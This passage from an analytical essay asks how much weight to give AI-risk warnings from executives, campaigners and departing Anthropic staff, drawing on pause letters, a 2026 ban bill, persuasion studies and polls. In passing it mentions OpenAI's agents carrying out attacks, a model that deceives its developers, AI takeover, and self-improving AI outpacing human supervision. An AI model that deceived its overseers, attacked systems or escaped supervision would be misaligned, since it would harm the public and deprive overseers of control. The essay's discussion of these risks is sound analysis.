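| What restraint they can deliver | A delay to their own models | None | Their own labour |

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that AI companies work with new models weeks before the public does and see early training data on later models months ahead, so an outsider may miss a sudden improvement. But Molina and Rowland were right about the ozone layer when DuPont was wrong, even though DuPont knew far more about making CFCs. Outsiders are at less of a disadvantage in judging whether anyone could control an AI much more capable than people, because the companies have not answered that question either.

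How much a listener can learn from a proposal depends partly on who would lose by it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 and that a ban would prevent it. The ban would also deprive society of benefits worth 10, so it is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 10%. A campaigner who would lose only 2 from the ban would want it if the chance is above 2%, while a developer that would lose 40 would want it only if the chance is above 40%.

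With these numbers, a campaigner's demand for a ban shows only that they think the danger is above 2%. The same demand from a developer would be alarming. Opposition to a ban, however, is more informative when it comes from a campaigner. By this reasoning, Amodei's opposition to a pause does not show that he thinks the danger is small.

Advocates also have interests of their own. A group that campaigns against a danger will find it harder to raise money if people stop fearing that danger. The Future of Life Institute, which organised two of the best-known appeals about AI, received $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015 and a much larger gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, in 2021. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) records a complaint from other critics of AI that people who worry about extinction have not dealt properly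 with conflicts of interest, including among political advisers. Such interests are a reason to check an advocate's claims, just as they are with a company's.

### From a pause to a ban

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the companies did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, according to Bristow and colleagues, but no leading company paused.

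The biologists' letter of 1974 had much more effect than the 2023 letter, perhaps partly because its signers did the experiments they wanted to halt. They could begin by stopping their own work, and they knew most of the people they were addressing. Most signers of the 2023 letter were asking other people to stop, and no public funder like the National Institutes of Health could turn their request into rules.

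Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should have the same global priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did academics, politicians and philanthropists. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that these other signatories did not share the executives' possible self-interest. The statement proposed no specific action, which made it easier for people with different aims to sign.

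The statement let the companies point to independent scientists who shared their fears, and it let campaigners quote the companies. In September 2026, for example, Senator Bernie Sanders argued that the people building AI themselves admitted it could threaten humanity's future.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much more demanding statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that greatly surpasses people at almost every mental task, until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, but not Altman, Amodei or Hassabis.

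Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

| Text | What it asks for | When the restriction would end | Position of company heads |
|---|---|---|---|
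| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt to training systems stronger than GPT-4 | After at least six months | Musk signed |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Higher priority for the risk | It sets no restriction | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence | When scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign |
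| Sanders-Casar bill, September 2026 | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | The pause ends with federal rules; the ban is permanent | Amodei opposes stopping or pausing |

Apart from Musk, the company heads signed only the extinction statement, which required no sacrifice from them. Even an executive who is worried about the risk might reject a ban as unworkable, but their signatures are weak evidence of what any of them would give up.

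The bill has unusual allies. In mid-September Sanders and Bannon headlined a Washington forum called the Pro-Human Assembly. Sanders complained there that a handful of very rich people had made virtually all the decisions about AI and that the public had had almost no say, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. This objection resembles the one critics made about Asilomar, and it would apply even if every company head were sincere.

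### Why advocates find pacing too weak

Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI told TechCrunch that the 60- to 90-day waiting period in Amodei's pacing plan was too short. He thought the plan would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically, and that the industry could still get dangerously close to the full self-improvement Amodei opposes.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object to the plan's basic method of having a regulator approve models one at a time. They argue that this cannot be done safely because nobody knows how to predict reliably how dangerous a model will become, and that companies might carry on much as before "with a stamp of approval".

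If they are right, a ban on superintelligence alone would face the same difficulty. A developer might not know that a system surpassed human abilities until after training it. Officials would have to base the limit on something they could measure in advance, such as computing power, and might set it far too high or too low. The bill's broader pause would avoid much of this problem because officials would not need to predict what each model could do, but it would also stop a larger amount of useful work.

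Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Sanders answers that a driver heading for a cliff should brake instead of just easing off the accelerator. This comparison leaves out competition between countries. If only the United States paused, Chinese developers could continue, so supporters of a pause need an agreement with China even more than Amodei does.

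Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of Amodei's plan but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for it. He points out that the only federal bill the company had promoted was the weak draft that leaked in October. He thinks Anthropic's record fits a company that wants to race towards self-improving AI with as little democratic oversight as possible. That judgement seems too harsh, since Anthropic endorsed SB 53, although the law leaves companies a great deal of freedom.

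Bullock also proposed that somebody write the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. This is a useful test because advocates, who cannot slow a model's development themselves, can draft a bill that forces a developer to be specific about what it supports.

### Musk on both sides

Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023, the same month he incorporated xAI. The six-month pause would have applied only to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, so OpenAI would have had to wait while a new company with no models could have used the time to catch up.

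Musk's signature is weak evidence that he feared AI, because a founder who only wanted to delay his competitors could also have signed. But he had been warning about AI since at least 2014, and his later support for SB 1047, which would have regulated his company xAI, went against his interests more than signing the letter did.

By 2026 Elon Musk had commercial interests on several sides. NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End* describes him as a longtime critic of Anthropic and, through SpaceXAI, one of its suppliers of computing power. Any warning he has given since founding xAI is best treated as a developer's, even when it appears in a campaign group's letter.

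### Jacob Coxon resigns

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Coxon had worked on pretraining at the two companies for three years. Some reports, including NDTV's, gave the impression that he had spent all three at Anthropic, but according to Axios he had been a junior employee there for only four months. He knew how companies train frontier models but had had little time to see how Anthropic's leaders made decisions.

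Coxon wrote, from experience that outsiders lack, that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers use milder words with the press than in private. If their warnings were mainly marketing, they would be expected to use stronger words in public. His account is second-hand evidence of what his colleagues believe, and is no evidence that they are right.

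He was less worried about existing models. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he told CNN there was "no risk of extinction" from them, though they might damage infrastructure by hacking. He feared a later system that improved faster than people could supervise it. He urged other researchers to consider whether they should continue just because the work would happen anyway, and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

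It is hard to say how much he lost by resigning. He gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies about two months before its shares began trading. Technology companies often make new employees wait a year before they own any shares. If Anthropic did, he left without any. He also gained a huge audience, although he could not have been sure that he would.

A former employee who still owns shares in the company would lose money if Congress banned its main product, so calling for a ban goes against their financial interest. But a vaguer warning that AI is astonishingly powerful might raise the share price, if Serazio is right that danger has commercial appeal.

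Daniel Kokotajlo's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 is clearer evidence of sincerity. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares that made up most of his wealth. An employee who was not worried would have had little reason to risk so much for the right to criticise. OpenAI later said it would not take shares back from former staff who had refused. Kokotajlo has since founded the AI Futures Project, so his warnings are now part of his career.

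Agreements like that one also make employees' silence harder to interpret. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's contracts discouraged staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. If speaking out can cost an employee a fortune, outsiders should not take most employees' silence as a sign that they are not worried.

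### The colleagues who stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, though he thought the risk from existing models was low. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

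Hubinger did not resign, though some coverage suggested he had. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, for example, put his estimate under the heading "AI researchers quit over fears". The difference matters because Hubinger kept his salary and any shares he had, and could keep working on the problem, which Anthropic gives as its own reason for staying at the frontier. Coxon thinks this reasoning traps the company in a race, because its staff believe nobody else will act responsibly.

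Hubinger's estimate of the danger fits Anthropic's public message and could make its technology seem very powerful. His admission that the company has no plan is more informative because customers and investors would rather hear that Anthropic knows how to control what it is building, and the company was about to offer its shares to the public.

Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Senior staff see more, but they have also often spent years among people who expect AI to be transformative. Warnings from three people who share an employer, its test results and many of its assumptions are not independent of one another.

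The posts drew responses from Congress within about a day. Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for an AI "kill switch", and Senator Ted Cruz, a strong supporter of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Axios remarks that Amodei and others had given it similar warnings for years. Perhaps Coxon persuaded people because he had quit. But the attacks OpenAI's agents carried out that summer had already alarmed Congress, and OpenAI's leaders had issued their own warnings days earlier, so nobody can tell how much his resignation added.

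### Speakers who argue against their own interest

In a 1966 study, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested whether speakers are more persuasive when they argue against their own interest. Participants read the views of either a criminal or a prosecutor on how tough the courts should be. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for leniency, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for tougher courts.

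The audience can matter too. In a 1978 study, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken gave students a politician's speech against industrial pollution. The students found the speech more persuasive, and the politician more sincere, if they believed he had given it to a pro-business audience rather than to environmentalists. The political scientist Adam Berinsky later studied corrections of the false rumour that President Obama's health-care law would create "death panels", and found that they worked best when they came from a Republican, who had no party reason to defend the law.

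These findings suggest that Cruz's remark should have carried more weight than a similar one from Sanders. They also suggest why a developer's warning can be so persuasive, since companies do not usually announce that their products may kill people. But everyone in the first study could see what the criminal stood to gain or lose, whereas listeners disagree about whether a warning hurts the AI company that gives it. Someone who thinks the warning is an advertisement will hear a company arguing for its own interest. Coxon seems to have anticipated this when he insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt".

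A researcher could test how the source of a warning affects people's reactions by showing them the same warning about AI, attributed to a chief executive, a campaigner, a university scientist or someone who had just resigned. Telling some participants that warnings attract investors, and others that warnings lead to regulation, would show how much the source's supposed motive matters.

### What the polls show about trust

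Polls suggest that Americans distrust AI executives but share many of their fears. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. At least 47% of respondents must therefore have held both views. Someone can, without contradiction, believe an executive's warning that a product is dangerous and doubt the same executive's promise to handle it safely.

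Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a May 2026 Morning Consult poll that asked 1,501 adults whom they trusted to make decisions about AI. In the poll, 54% trusted independent scientists at least somewhat, compared with 47% for the general public and 36% for Congress. AI chief executives were trusted a lot by 13% and not at all by 34%.

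On regulation, 26% of respondents preferred an AI chief executive to their own member of Congress, 34% preferred the member of Congress and 40% were unsure. Among people who used AI several times a day, 44% preferred the executive and 34% the member of Congress. Using AI may make people trust the companies, or people who trust the companies may use AI more. The network presented the poll at a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, but the result is hardly favourable to them.

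ScienceBlog describes research finding that Americans trust AI scientists less than climate scientists, apparently because of widespread anxiety about AI across party lines.

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times reported, which ended on 20 September, 69% of respondents had followed news of the calls to slow AI down. A slowdown would be good in the view of 55%, while 13% thought it would be bad. Yet 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, so the warnings had not reassured most people that the companies were acting responsibly. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

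Support for stronger measures depends on the options the pollster offers. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports a mid-September survey for Politico in which 48% favoured a pause in AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans want to slow development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four choices about pace, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping until somebody could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. In the same poll, 86% wanted independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The public seems to prefer slower development to a permanent ban.

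A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, found that majorities considered AI's benefits a good reason to develop expert-level and superhuman AI, and its risks a good reason not to. This mixed finding is more believable because a group campaigning for a ban might have preferred to leave out the result about benefits.

People who believe in the danger don't necessarily act on it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in early summer. Some 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A politician who read only the first figure would greatly overestimate how many votes a ban would win.

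In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners are wrong to focus on extinction, because people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp and cannot connect extinction to their own lives. Their tests with 1,063 respondents supported talking instead about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. Most of the researchers work for advocacy groups and want to know which messages mobilise people, which is a separate question from which danger is largest.

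The warnings may also be hurting the companies. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* suggests that executives have helped make AI unpopular by repeatedly describing how it could ruin lives, and cites a March 2026 poll in which 57% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. People also dislike AI because of lost jobs, cheating and energy use, so the poll does not show how much damage the warnings did. But if the warnings are partly to blame, they are a poor way to attract ordinary customers, even if they impress investors.

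### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Many researchers who study the harms AI already causes dislike extinction warnings from campaigners as much as from companies. They objected to the 2023 pause letter because they thought it drew attention to speculative dangers and away from existing ones, such as biased decisions, false information and loss of privacy. A *Nature* editorial that June made the same complaint. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the editorial's comparison of the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand", and its claim that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

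Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument in steps. Talk of extinction supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI. The conclusion is that, if it does these things, it distracts people from harms that are happening now.

They doubt most of these steps. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the growth in investment. Executives in other industries have also dominated debates about regulation, usually by playing down risks, as tobacco companies did. California's Governor Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophes. One member of the team, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute and so has an interest in the answer, but anyone can check these examples.

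The charge that warnings about future AI serve to protect existing products from regulation fits some of the companies better than it fits the campaigners. In 2023 Altman asked the Senate to license future systems while OpenAI lobbied in Brussels for lighter duties on existing ones. A lawmaker who heard only his testimony might have concluded that existing AI needed little regulation. This does not show that Altman exaggerated the future danger. Advocates who asked for an immediate pause are unlikely to have been trying to protect existing products.

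In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how news about AI's catastrophic risks affects public opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were or how much they would matter.

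Headlines about catastrophic AI risks raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Readers considered these harms more likely than extinction regardless of which headlines they had read.

One exception came in the second study, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. It did not recur in the larger third study, where the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been due to chance.

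This is good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about legislatures and charities. A person can rate two dangers as serious, but committees have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited money, so they have to set priorities. According to Bristow and colleagues, researchers who work on present harms worry about this competition for money, recruits and officials' attention, although others dispute that they have lost much to it. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. For instance, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

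Outside audits and whistleblower protections could expose both a biased hiring system and a model that deceives its developers. Campaigners who ask for these measures have less need to decide which danger matters more.

Price objects more strongly to dismissing extinction warnings because of who benefits from them. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The day before its 1986 launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied parts for its boosters, warned managers that cold weather could make the seals fail. The managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, but its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

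Price suggests that an acceptable risk from AI would be no higher than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about 1 in 10 million. Hubinger's estimate of 10% is a million times that. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one covers a single flight and the other a decade. But a listener could divide Hubinger's estimate by a thousand to allow for self-interest and error, and still find the danger far too high to ignore.

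Price's principle is a strong reason to investigate a warning even if the speaker profits from it. It is less useful for choosing between Amodei's waiting period and Sanders's ban, because both men already take the danger seriously. That choice also depends on whether each measure would work, what it would cost and what other countries would do.
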